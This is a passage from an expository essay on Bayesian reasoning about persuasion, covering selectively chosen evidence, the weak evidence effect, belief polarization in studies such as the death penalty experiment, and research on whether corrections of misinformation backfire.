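The same four arguments can make the claim 70% probable or 2% probable, depending on how hard the listener thinks the advocate searched. A listener who doesn't know whether the advocate spent an hour or a year on the case has no obvious correct answer. The model also assumes that the advocate can tell which arguments are best and wants to use them. A participant in the chat objected that people often start with arguments they are emotionally attached to, and a weak argument from someone like that is much less informative about the arguments they left out.

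As with a fixed bias, strong messages do not backfire. If all four arguments had a quality of 1.5, the evidence would favour the claim by about 140 to 1. It would hardly matter that six others were no better, since this is likely whether the claim is true or false.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) shows that when noise is normal, selection can make evidence more informative to a listener who anticipates it. For example, the highest of ten independent normal errors has a standard deviation only 0.59 times that of a single error. The result depends on evidence having no limit to how good it can look. In the model in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), evidence can take only a few values. An advocate with enough evidence can almost always find some with the top value, so the listener eventually learns nothing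 from seeing it.

### Do people treat weak evidence this way?

People sometimes lower their estimate of how likely something is after hearing weak evidence for it. Brown University (2011) announced experiments by its psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, who named this the *weak evidence effect*. In one question, quoted in the forum post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, they asked how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric in 2025. People gave lower answers if they had first read that a bill passed by the Senate offered a $250 tax credit for buying one. Other people saw the sentence about the tax credit on its own and rated it as evidence in favour.

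A Bayesian might reason that a questioner who mentions a $250 credit has nothing better to mention. But people might also focus on one weak cause and forget the others, which would be an error. The answers fit both explanations.

*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) reports an experiment that can distinguish them. Two contestants see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, that a judge cannot see. One contestant wins a reward if the judge decides that the average length is above 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. Each may show the judge one stick. The 723 participants first said which stick each contestant would choose from an example set, and then took the role of judge.

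Two-thirds of the participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a weak stick, only an inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, their average belief in the contestant's case fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The average stayed at 50.1 among the other third. The selection account predicts this difference, but the weakness of the evidence alone does not explain it, since both groups saw equally weak sticks.

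Barnett and colleagues measured people's expectations instead of assigning them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much thought they gave to the task. The statistical comparison of models is less decisive than the difference between the groups. The best selection model scored −16.4 on a measure where lower is better, and a model in which people count any evidence below some acceptable strength as negative scored −13.3. That gap is small relative to the standard errors, which were 9 or more.

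If people were certain of seeing the strongest stick, their beliefs should have moved much further. Suppose each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from 1 to 9. If the longest of the five is 6 inches, there are 4,651 possible ordered sets of lengths, and the average length exceeds 5 inches in only 126 of them. The judge's belief that the average exceeds 5 inches should therefore fall to about 3%. People's average answer of 34.7 makes more sense if they thought that contestants tended to show longer sticks, which is how the best-fitting model represents contestants.

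Farina and colleagues found a similar shortfall when participants knew exactly how much selection was possible. A sender saw 1, 3, 10 or 50 pieces of evidence, depending on the treatment, and could show a receiver at most one or three. The sender wanted the receiver's guess to be high, and the receiver wanted it to be accurate. Receivers became more sceptical as the sender had more to choose from, but their guesses were too high in every treatment. Some senders withheld flattering evidence when they knew the truth was unfavourable, which reduced the need for scepticism, but receivers were still too trusting. People who correct too little for selection will backfire *less* often than they should, so weak evidence sometimes persuades them when it should move them the other way.

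The weak evidence effect also depends on how expert people think the source is, according to Barnett and colleagues. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn and her co-authors studied faint praise, as when someone says only that James is punctual and polite. They added to Bayes' rule the assumption that a source who knew anything better would have said so. The resulting model predicted when faint praise would lower people's opinions and fitted the study's data well without any adjustable parameters. A stranger's silence about James's intelligence tells us very little, because we wouldn't expect a stranger to know how intelligent he is.

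A message can also lead people to conclude the opposite of what it seems to imply, by changing what they believe about something else. Bhui and Gershman's *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages* discusses the car rental firm Avis, which advertised that it was only number two and therefore tried harder. Being second is normally a sign of lower quality. But if the market leader owes its position to a bigger advertising budget, a smaller firm must have won its customers some other way, perhaps through higher quality.

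Bhui and Gershman gave 2,000 people a story about a fictitious rental market and analysed 1,711 of the responses. When the story said that both companies advertised about equally, the share who said the slogan made them more likely to choose the second company fell by 10 percentage points, as this reasoning predicts. They make a similar argument about glowing product reviews, which readers should discount most heavily when fakes are common. However, if good and bad products attract equally many fakes, readers should at worst ignore a glowing review. It should lower their opinion of the product only if bad products attract more fakes.

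### Backfiring on average

All of these people obey the rule that a Bayesian cannot expect to move in a known direction. The person who assumes a bias of 5 expects reports to be centred on 5, with a variance of 2. Almost all of those reports will be positive and half will be below 5, so this person expects to move away from the message almost half of the time. They expect to move towards it by just as much in the other half. Moves in opposite directions can also balance on average when one is more frequent than the other. In the chat in Gwern's essay, someone asked whether the expected change in belief was still zero when advocates choose their best arguments. Gwern thought so, because a listener who expects little from an opponent will revise "massively upward" after hearing something excellent.

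A series of messages can therefore backfire on average only if the messages are weaker than the receiver expected from that source. In the example, the average shift is (average report − 5)/2, so reports that average 2 produce an average shift of −1.5 for a person who starts from 0 each time. Messages could be weaker than expected for several reasons.

The truth may be lower than the person thought. If it is −3 and the source does exaggerate by 5, the reports will average 2, and a person who moves down gets closer to the truth. But the reports will also average 2 if the truth is 2 and the source is honest. The person then has a misspecified model, and more reports move their opinion further from the truth. If they are certain of the bias, their opinion will settle at −3 after enough reports, 5 units below the truth. If they start out unsure of the bias, with a variance of 1, they will split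 the surprise evenly between the truth and the bias and settle at −1.5. They cannot learn which was responsible from the same source, however many more reports they hear. A third possibility is that an experimenter picked weak messages that the source would not normally have used.

The average shift looks the same in each case, so an experimenter cannot tell from it whether people became better or worse informed. The experimenter would also need to know the truth and what people expected the source to say.

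Someone trying to persuade others can apply a similar test. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* extends the result about Anne and Bob in *Information Validates the Prior* to claims that are either true or false. If Anne thinks a claim is more probable than Bob does, and they agree about how the evidence arises, she should expect more informative evidence to raise Bob's belief on average. If she expects her evidence to backfire on average, she must think Bob disagrees with her about how it arises. She might then do better to show him how she chose her evidence than to send him more of it.

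## Opposite reactions to the same evidence

Two people who expect different things of a source can shift their beliefs in opposite directions after hearing the same report. Psychologists have often concluded that at least one of them must be reasoning badly. For a yes-or-no claim, that is correct if the two agree on how likely the report would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false.

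### Why people who agree on the likelihoods move together

Write out Bayes' rule for a claim H and for its opposite, given the same evidence D, and divide the first by the second. The probability of the evidence cancels, which leaves

P(H | D) / P(not H | D) = [P(D | H) / P(D | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The left-hand side is the person's odds on the claim after the evidence, the last bracket is their odds before it, and the middle bracket is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above one raises the odds of anyone who is not already certain, and a ratio below one lowers them. Two people who agree on both likelihoods have the same ratio, so the evidence cannot move them in opposite directions, and their priors affect only how far each of them moves.

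Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2011), in *Polarization and Ambiguity*, extend the result to an unknown number with finitely many possible values. They show that one person's whole distribution cannot shift up while the other's shifts down. If A's shifts up, A's probability for the lowest value cannot rise and A's probability for the highest cannot fall, so the evidence must be at least as probable under the highest value as under the lowest. B's downward shift implies the reverse, so the evidence must be equally probable under both. Repeating the argument for the next value up, and so on, shows that the evidence is equally probable under every value, so neither person's distribution should have changed.

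### When the source may be dishonest

Now suppose an honest source reports the truth 90% of the time and a dishonest one 10% of the time. A and B agree on these rates but disagree about whether their source is honest.

| | Before | After hearing "true" | After hearing "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's probability for the claim | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| A's probability that the source is honest | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
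| B's probability for the claim | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| B's probability that the source is honest | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

For A, the probability of hearing "true" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if the claim is true and 0.18 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 4.6, which raises A's odds from 4 to about 18. B thinks the source is probably dishonest, so B's probabilities of hearing "true" are 0.18 if the claim is true and 0.82 if it is false. The same report therefore lowers B's odds from 1/4 to about 1/18.

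B's belief moves away from the report's claim only because B thinks the source is more likely to mislead than to inform. If B thought the two were equally likely, B would ignore the report. Each person also becomes more confident in their opinion of the source, because they expected this report.

### Which unknowns can split people

*Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), by the cognitive scientists Jern, Chang and Kemp, classified the situations in which two people using Bayes' rule can react in opposite ways to the same evidence. They extended the work in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014). They used Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it. Both people accept the same diagram and the same probabilities for each arrow. They may differ only in their priors for the variables that have no arrows pointing into them.

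If nothing depends on the data, there are seven ways to connect a hypothesis, the data and one further variable. In four of them, every path from a starting variable to the data passes through the hypothesis. In these four, both people give the data the same probability once we fix whether the hypothesis is true, so the proof above applies.

Beliefs can move in opposite directions in the other three cases. In the first, the hypothesis and the further variable both affect the data, as when the data also depend on the source's honesty. In the second, the further variable is something like a worldview, which affects both how plausible the hypothesis is and what the data would mean. In the third, the further variable determines both the hypothesis and the data, which have no direct link to each other. Beliefs can then move in opposite directions only if that variable has at least three possible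 values.

Many psychologists held that the same evidence could move rational people's beliefs closer together but not further apart. The classification undermines this view, because networks that allow one also allow the other. When Jern and colleagues filled in the three networks with random probabilities, beliefs moved apart in 5–12% of trials. Divergence therefore doesn't require finely tuned probabilities, but these trials don't measure how often people meet situations that produce it.

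### The death penalty experiment

The most cited experiment on polarization appears in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 24 strong supporters and 24 strong opponents of the death penalty. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared states. For each study, the students read a summary of the results, then details, criticisms and replies, and rated the study's quality.

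Both groups preferred the study that agreed with them. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the conduct of the study supporting deterrence at 1.5 and the study against it at −1.6, while opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. After both studies, supporters said their belief in deterrence had risen by 1.4 points, and opponents said theirs had fallen by 1.8. After reading only a study's summary, however, both groups had moved towards its findings.

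These figures are the students' own reports of how much their opinions had changed, not differences between opinions measured before and after. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people and found even larger reported changes, of 2.8 and −3.5 points. But they say that no replication comparing opinions before and after has found polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), for example, found it only in reported changes. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence does make moderate opinions more extreme, but infrequently. People may be reporting which side they felt the evidence favoured. If so, there is less divergence to explain than the 1979 result suggests.

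Lee Ross and Craig Anderson later described polarization as "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable". Lord and colleagues' criticism was narrower. They accepted that people may reasonably find a study more convincing when it fits what they already know, but they thought the students were wrong to then use such studies as further support for the same belief.

A simple model illustrates this criticism. Half of all studies are sound and give the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest are flawed and give it 50% of the time. A supporter who is 80% sure that the death penalty deters reads one study on each side. After reading both, they should think the unfavourable study is 74% likely to be flawed and the favourable one only 45% likely. Yet they should remain 80% sure of deterrence, because one result of each kind is equally probable whether or not the death penalty deters. They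 doubt the unfavourable study more because of their prior, so if that doubt makes them more confident, they count the prior twice.

### Can a Bayesian account explain the result?

Jern and colleagues reply that mixed results need not cancel out if something else is also unknown. They offer two models of the death penalty experiment, without claiming that either describes how the students actually reasoned.

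In the first, researchers tend to find what most experts believe. If the experts are right, a study reaches the right answer 90% of the time. If they are wrong, the bias works against the truth and a study is right only half the time. Two studies therefore disagree 18% of the time when the experts are right and 50% of the time when they are wrong, so disagreement suggests that the experts are wrong. After seeing two studies disagree, a supporter who thinks the experts probably reject deterrence raises their probability that it works from 0.80 to 0.88, while an opponent who thinks the experts probably accept it lowers theirs from 0.20 to 0.12.

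This explanation fits the students badly. According to Guess and Coppock, the initial survey also asked whether research supported the student's view, and Lord and colleagues chose students who answered consistently. The supporters would therefore have thought that research favoured deterrence. If both sides have that kind of confidence in the experts, their beliefs move closer together in the same model, to 0.69 and 0.31.

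The second model is more plausible. In it, the death penalty's effect has four possible strengths, and people call it a deterrent if the strength is either of the top two. A study has a 70% chance of finding the true strength and a 10% chance of finding each of the other three. A supporter gives the four strengths, from weakest to strongest, probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and an opponent gives them 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Both then read two studies, the first finding the weakest effect and the second the strongest. The supporter concludes that the first study is probably wrong, and raises the probability that the death penalty is a deterrent from 0.80 to 0.85. The opponent concludes that the second is probably wrong, and lowers that probability from 0.20 to 0.15.

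Here the two people agree on how probable each finding is for every strength of effect. The theorem of Baliga and colleagues still holds, because the supporter's whole distribution has not moved up. The probability of a very weak effect has also risen, from 0.10 to 0.13. Both middle values have lost probability, and the supporter had given the middle value more probability relative to the extreme value on the weak side than on the strong side.

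The models also reproduce most of the changes after each study. The exception is that supporters who read the unfavourable study second became slightly more convinced of deterrence, when they should have become less convinced. Lord and colleagues did not report how much the answers varied, so this may be chance. If it is real, it is a worse problem for a Bayesian account than the final divergence. Jern and colleagues point out that no Bayesian can hold a belief that every possible outcome would strengthen. For example, a Bayesian gambler could not become surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball landed on red, black or green.

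They also reinterpret an experiment by Daniel Batson, in which people read that church leaders had covered up evidence against the divinity of Jesus. Strong believers became more certain of their faith, while weaker believers became less certain. In the model, believers expect Christians to face such challenges if Jesus is divine, while sceptics think that God would prevent them. The model therefore treats the story only as a challenge to Christians and leaves out its content, which was evidence that Jesus was not divine. A believer might reasonably disbelieve the story, but that alone would leave their faith unchanged, not strengthen it.

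Jern and colleagues tested the theory with assumptions they could control by giving 417 people a medical puzzle with the same structure as the four-strength model. A patient had one of four diseases, two in each of two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease was. Two tests then pointed to diseases in different classes. According to the theory, people should have become more certain of the likelier class if one test pointed to a common disease in that class and the other to a rare disease in the other class. With other pairs of results, they should have become less certain or stayed equally certain.

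People responded to the difference, but many gave the wrong answer. When they should have become more certain, 43% did so if the experimenters first asked them which test was more likely to be right, compared with 22% in the control condition. Without that question, the most common response was to become *less* certain. People can therefore diverge for good reasons when they are shown the structure, but this result doesn't establish that the Stanford students did so.

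### Why whole groups diverge

A further unknown explains how one supporter and one opponent can move apart. In *Apparent Bias*, Benoît and Dubra (2019) ask why supporters *in general* would interpret the evidence favourably and opponents unfavourably. If people's opinions about the further unknown were unrelated to their opinions about the claim, as many supporter-opponent pairs would converge as diverge, and the groups would not polarize.

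Their answer is that similar evidence in the past has already sorted people into the two groups. Suppose places adopt the death penalty either because murder is about to rise or for unrelated political reasons. In the first case, murder rises in 72% of these places if the death penalty deters and in 80% if it does not. In the second, it rises in 9% and 10%. A study of two places finds a rise in one and a fall in the other. If rising crime drives adoption, the probability of this result is 40% with deterrence and 32% without it, so the study is evidence for deterrence. If politics drives adoption, the probabilities are 16.4% and 18%, so the study is evidence against deterrence.

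Everyone starts with a 50% belief in deterrence. A gives the rising-crime explanation a 17.1% probability, and B gives it 1.3%. After the first study, A's belief in deterrence is 50.1% and B's is 47.9%. After a second study with the same result, A rises to 53.0% and B falls to 46.2%. Everyone who was above 48.5% after the first study moves up after the second, and everyone who was below it moves down.

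The theory predicts that groups will not polarize when the meaning of the evidence depends on an unfamiliar question, because their earlier opinions do not reflect their views on that question. Miller and colleagues found polarization over the death penalty but not over affirmative action, and suggested that people knew less about the arguments on affirmative action. Benoît and Dubra cite this as support, but admit that these experiments were not designed to test their theory. The shifts in their example are also only a few percentage points.

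### Does the disagreement last?

In the death penalty example, the four combinations of causes predict that murder will rise in different shares of places in the long run (72%, 80%, 9% and 10%). People who keep seeing new cases will therefore eventually agree on the truth, but this can take a long time. If the true rate is 72%, it takes data from about 160 places, on average, for the evidence to favour 72% over 80% by 20 to 1. That is over three times the number of US states. Until then, another mixed study will still push the views of the strongest believers and doubters further apart.

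In the example with the dishonest source, the disagreement never ends. An honest source reporting on a true claim says "true" 90% of the time, and so does a dishonest source reporting on a false one. A and B cannot distinguish these possibilities however many reports they hear, and they settle at 0.97 and 0.03. To agree, they would have to test the source on a question whose answer they already know.

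According to Benoît and Dubra, the political scientist John Bullock showed in 2009 that unbiased people can also polarize when the quantity they are estimating changes over time. This polarization need not last either. If two people use the Kalman filter from the earlier example, with the same assumptions about drift and noise, each new report eventually halves the gap between their estimates.

Other models drop Bayes' rule. Baliga and colleagues consider people who dislike ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. These people plan a prediction for every possible signal, partly to hedge against ambiguity, and then update so that they will still want to follow the plan. Two such people with sufficiently extreme and opposite beliefs move apart after a neutral signal, which a Bayesian would ignore. But after the strongest possible signal for either side, both move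 towards that side, so this kind of polarization depends on the evidence being of middling strength. Zimper and Ludwig's *On attitude polarization under Bayesian learning with non-additive beliefs* uses a different model of ambiguity, in which the divergence can persist however much evidence people share. Zimper and Ludwig describe this divergence as a psychological bias.

Limited memory can also make disagreement grow. *Updating Beliefs with Ambiguous Evidence* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2013) studies people who interpret each unclear signal and then remember only the interpretation. It proves that this can be the best policy for someone with such a memory who cares little about the distant future, but it can also move the beliefs of people with the same evidence further and further apart.

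Baker (2022), in *Mathematical models of confirmation bias*, models people who discount unwelcome observations. In the simplest model, two people with opposite preferences settle on opposite sides of the truth, at a distance that depends on how strongly they discount and how noisy the observations are. More evidence makes both of them surer without bringing them closer. Like A and B, they disagree permanently, but the evidence would have settled their question if they had weighed it fairly.

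### Could you rationally expect to polarize?

A and B each see a 69% chance of hearing "true" and moving apart, and a 31% chance of hearing "false" and making a larger move the other way, so neither expects their belief to change on average. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, objects that real polarization is often predictable by the people it happens to. For example, a student who moves to a liberal city can expect to become more liberal. Standard Bayesian models, including those of Jern and colleagues and of Benoît and Dubra, rule out such predictable shifts.

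Dorst argues that such drift can still be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a rational person cannot be sure how to respond to it. In his example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make a word. A fair coin toss determined whether it can. If there is a word, she has an even chance of finding it.

On the standard account, Haley becomes certain if she finds a word. If she doesn't, her probability should fall to 1/3. These happen a quarter and three quarters of the time, so the average is 1/2, where she started. Dorst says that when there is a word she has missed, the letters still look like a word, and she should respond to that by going up to 2/3. The average is then

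1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.58

Someone whose evidence is clear when it points one way but ambiguous when it points the other can expect to become more confident, yet she is never less accurate than on the standard account and is sometimes more accurate. People who look harder for flaws in their opponents' arguments face a similar asymmetry, since finding a flaw is clear evidence and failing to find one is ambiguous. Dorst proves that a long series of such steps can predictably lead someone to a conclusion they now think is wrong, even though they expect each step to make them more accurate. The divergence between opposing sides can grow as evidence accumulates.

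A standard Bayesian will reply that Haley always knows whether she has found a word, so she should treat not finding one as evidence and lower her confidence that there is one to 1/3. If she knew that 2/3 was the right response, she could infer that there was a word, because 2/3 is right only when there is one. Dorst answers that she may know how confident she is without knowing whether she should be that confident. The philosopher Bernhard Salow, whose work inspired Dorst's, draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that ambiguity would permit predictable polarization, and he takes this as a reason to deny that rational people can be unsure what their evidence supports.

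The dispute is therefore about whether Haley can be required to respond to a hint that she cannot be sure is there. Dorst notes that people polarize most when evidence is complex or mixed, as his theory predicts. But wishful thinkers would show the same pattern, since unclear evidence is easier to interpret in their own favour.

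## How often people's opinions backfire

A Bayesian moves away from a message only if they hold particular beliefs about its source, for example that the source exaggerates. If people's opinions backfired all the time, either they would hold such beliefs about nearly everyone or they would not be Bayesians. For some years, people's opinions did seem to backfire often, at least about politics.

### The weapons in Iraq

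That impression came largely from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). For the study, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news story in autumn 2005 in which President Bush defended the Iraq war in words that might suggest Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some students, chosen at random, also read that an official report had found no stockpiles and no active weapons programme. Everyone then rated, on a five-point scale, the claim that Iraq had the weapons but hid or destroyed them just before the invasion.

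Among the 33 conservatives, agreement with the claim was 32% without the correction and 64% with it. Among the other 97 students, the correction lowered agreement from 22% to 13%.

The following spring, Nyhan and Reifler tested 197 more students. Correcting the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue raised conservatives' agreement with it from 36% to 67%. But with a reworded version of the weapons story, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons, the opposite of the first result. Correcting the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research persuaded moderates and conservatives but had no clear effect on liberals. Nyhan (2021) later counted backfires in two of the five studies.

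The subgroups were also small, with 33 conservatives split between two groups. The difference between 32% and 64% therefore has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, so the true effect could have been anything from roughly zero to twice the observed difference. However, the effect was statistically significant in a regression that used all the students and the full five-point scale.

Distrust of the media could explain why the conservatives moved away from what the media reported if they expected a slant, but not if they only doubted the media's accuracy. Nyhan and Reifler thought distrust couldn't explain it, because people who distrust a source should ignore it.

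In their second round of experiments, Nyhan and Reifler roughly tested the biased-source explanation by attributing the stories at random to either the New York Times or FoxNews.com. If conservatives were adjusting for a liberal slant, the stories should have backfired less when attributed to Fox, but the source made no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because nothing changed except the title at the top of the page. Nyhan and Reifler suggest instead that people argue against unwelcome information and end up with more reasons for their view than they started with.

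### Larger experiments

Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and corrected claims on 52 issues. They chose polarized issues on which backfire seemed most likely, but found no backfire.

Guess and Coppock ran three survey experiments in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* In one, about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, they showed a nationally representative sample evidence that gun control either reduces or increases gun violence. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects eight details without changing the conclusion. It reports that the effects in all three experiments were in the direction of the information.

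Other studies agree. In *Processing political misinformation*, corrections of Donald Trump's claims left people believing those claims less than they had at the start, and the source of the correction mattered less than expected. Nyhan and Reifler themselves later joined Wood and Porter in correcting statements by Trump, and his supporters accepted the corrections. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* failed to reproduce an earlier backfire about vaccines, even though the researchers added a bare list of myths that should have made one especially likely. In *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, Coppock (2016) analysed 20 survey experiments using a Bayesian model of persuasion and found effects with all four of those properties.

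*Confronting Core Issues* reports one of a few exceptions, an experiment in which the language model GPT-3 wrote arguments against the positions each participant cared about most. Attitudes moved away from the arguments only when the arguments were "contentious and vitriolic". A Bayesian might take abuse as a sign that the speaker has no better argument, but anger could produce the same result. Coppock had earlier added threats and insults to evidence without causing backfire, so hostility may cause backfire only when the issue is very important to the reader.

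*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* comes closer to testing the effect of beliefs about the source. A standalone correction denies a claim that the reader has not met before. When the experimenters gave people reasons to be sceptical of the correction, the correction increased their reliance on the false claim in open-ended answers, but not on rating scales. This is roughly where a Bayesian model would predict backfire, but the result needs repeating because it appeared on only one of the two measures.

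### Why some people always seem to backfire

An average can hide a minority who move the wrong way. It is tempting to look for them by asking people for their opinion before and after a correction and counting those whose answers went up. But answers on a rating scale are noisy. Someone who gives a claim 6 out of 10 today might give it 7 next week without having changed their mind. The change that the experimenter records is

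recorded change = true opinion shift + second error − first error

If the errors in people's answers before and after a correction are independent and normal with standard deviation s, their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Suppose s is 1.5 and the correction lowers everyone's true opinion by exactly 1 point. 32% of people will give a higher answer after the correction, and 8% will give an answer at least two points higher, even though the correction backfired for nobody. Without any correction, 17% would give an answer at least two points higher.

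The problem gets worse if we look only at people who started with a low answer, because many of them happened to answer lower than they usually would. Their next answer will tend to be closer to the average, an effect called *regression to the mean*. The expected second answer is

average + r × (first answer − average)

where r is the item's *test–retest reliability*, the correlation between answers that the same people give on two occasions. If the average is 5, someone who first answered 1 should answer about 3.4 the second time when r is 0.4, and 1.6 when r is 0.85. A correction that lowers every opinion by 1 point would bring these down to 2.4 and 0.6. With the unreliable question, the people who believed the claim least appear to have backfired by 1.4 points.

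Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, tested this directly. In two experiments, 388 and 532 people rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10, then rated it again three weeks later. One group read a correction after each first rating and the other did not. Swire-Thompson and colleagues counted everyone whose belief had risen by at least two points.

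| | Belief rose after a correction | Belief rose with no correction |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 13% | 24% |
| Second experiment | 14% | 25% |

(The published text for the second experiment attaches the two percentages to the wrong groups, as its statistical test shows.) The corrections roughly halved the number of people whose belief went up, and the rise was not significantly more common with a correction than without one for any of the 21 claims. Without the uncorrected group, an experimenter might have reported that corrections backfired for one person in eight.

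The share of people who moved the wrong way ranged from about 3% to 34% across claims and was highest for the least reliable ones. Its correlation with reliability was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. If people were defending their worldview, they should have moved the wrong way more often on claims they considered important, but they did not. Low reliability may reflect the lack of a settled opinion rather than a badly worded question, for example on the claim about whether Marmite contains meat.

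Experiments like Nyhan and Reifler's avoid regression to the mean because they compare separate groups after the correction. But their results are still noisy, especially in small subgroups. If a correction has no effect and a researcher tests it in ten independent subgroups, there is a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant backfire.

*Searching for the Backfire Effect*, an earlier review by Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), suggests that this has happened. Political backfires appeared almost exclusively in subgroups, which differed from study to study. In one study the subgroup was politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin, in another it was people worried about vaccine side effects, and in another it was Republicans with a strong interest in politics. Researchers who measured belief with a single question found backfire in 37% of cases, compared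 with 8% for those who combined several questions. Single questions are usually less reliable, though the studies that used them may have differed in other ways too.

Some people's opinions could still backfire. If corrections stop many people's answers from drifting upwards, that effect could hide a few people whose opinions the corrections push up. To find those people, an experimenter would have to predict who they are, for example by asking all participants beforehand what they expect of the source.

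### A month of opposing tweets

The experiment that Chen and Zaman try to explain used a much longer exposure. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail and colleagues (2018) surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who regularly used Twitter. They paid a random selection of these users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side.

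Republicans ended the month more conservative. On a seven-point scale built from ten policy questions, the estimated change was 0.12 points for all Republicans invited to follow the account and 0.60 for those who followed it fully. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change was not statistically significant.

Chen and Zaman offer two explanations for the difference. Republicans may have assumed a stronger bias in the other side's messages than Democrats did, or Democrats may have thought the messages were noisier. They prefer the first because surveys show that Republicans distrust the mainstream media. But people may distrust a source because they think it is biased or because they think it is noisy, and many of the messages came from politicians and activists rather than news organisations. The difference may also not be real, since a significant effect in one group and an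 insignificant one in another can easily arise when the true effects are similar.

Messages of different strengths would distinguish between the two explanations. In the table, a positive number is a move towards the other party, and everyone's prior variance is 1. Republicans assume a bias of 5 and a noise variance of 1. The Democrats in the third column assume a bias of 3, and those in the fourth assume the same bias as Republicans but a noise variance of 5.

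| Distance of the message from one's own opinion | Republicans | Democrats who assume less bias | Democrats who assume more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| 8 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 |

With mild messages, Democrats who assume less bias can't be distinguished from those who assume more noise. With strong messages, the first group is easier to persuade than Republicans and the second is harder. But the fourth column could also describe Democrats who are surer of their own opinions, because a prior variance of 0.2 with a noise variance of 1 gives exactly the same shifts. The experimenter would therefore also have to ask people how sure they are.

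The experiment lasted a month, which counts against the noise explanation, because if each message has its own independent error, the errors largely cancel over that time. After 100 messages that average a distance of 2, the Republicans in the table would have moved by −2.97 and the Democrats who assume more noise by −2.86. Noise could explain a lasting difference only if people thought the messages shared errors, which is plausible for messages from one political camp.

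Some evidence supports Chen and Zaman's prediction that stronger messages would not have backfired. The political scientist David Redlawsk ran mock elections in which some people came to like their preferred candidate *more* after reading negative information. He and his colleagues later reported a tipping point, beyond which further bad news lowered people's opinion of the candidate. A Bayesian who expects a certain amount of mud-slinging would behave this way, but so would someone who defends a favourite until the bad news makes them anxious enough to think again, which is closer to Redlawsk's account.

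### Does backfire refute Bayesian accounts of belief?

The philosopher Daniel Williams has called backfire the "most damning" evidence against the idea that healthy people update their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way. Tappin and Gadsby (2019), in *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, reply that backfire is too rare to disprove this idea. Williams accepts that an occasional lapse does not matter, so his argument works only if people backfire regularly, and the large experiments did not find that they do.

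They add that several supposed backfires did not involve beliefs about facts. In some vaccine experiments, people became less willing to vaccinate even though their factual beliefs moved towards the evidence. French supporters of Marine Le Pen corrected their beliefs about immigration but did not change their voting intentions. Neither result violates Bayes' rule, which applies to beliefs but not to what people want. Researchers have since used the term even more broadly. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, the term covers side effects of educational videos, such as a greater willingness to share some kinds of manipulative content.

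Tappin and Gadsby also discuss experiments in which people rate evidence for their own side as more convincing, as the students in the death penalty experiment did. These experiments usually measure what people think of the evidence, not how far their beliefs move. Experimenters also cannot assign political loyalties at random, so they cannot easily tell whether people reject a study because they dislike its conclusion or because it conflicts with what they already believe. Rejecting a study for the second reason can be reasonable, as Lord and colleagues themselves accepted.

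This defends the Bayesian account well against refutation but gives it little positive support, as Tappin and Gadsby acknowledge. A Bayesian model can fit almost any pattern of ratings if the prior and likelihood can be chosen freely. Tappin and Gadsby recommend restricting that choice by measuring people's confidence and the shape of their priors. Moving in the right direction is also an easy test to pass. Someone who always moves 1% of the way toward each report, or always 90%, would pass it however strong or weak the evidence is.

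### Why corrections seldom backfire on a Bayesian

In Chen and Zaman's model, backfire can happen whenever a report falls between a person's opinion and what they expected the source to say. Partisans generally expect the other side to exaggerate, so the model might seem to predict frequent backfire, and the large experiments might seem to count against it.

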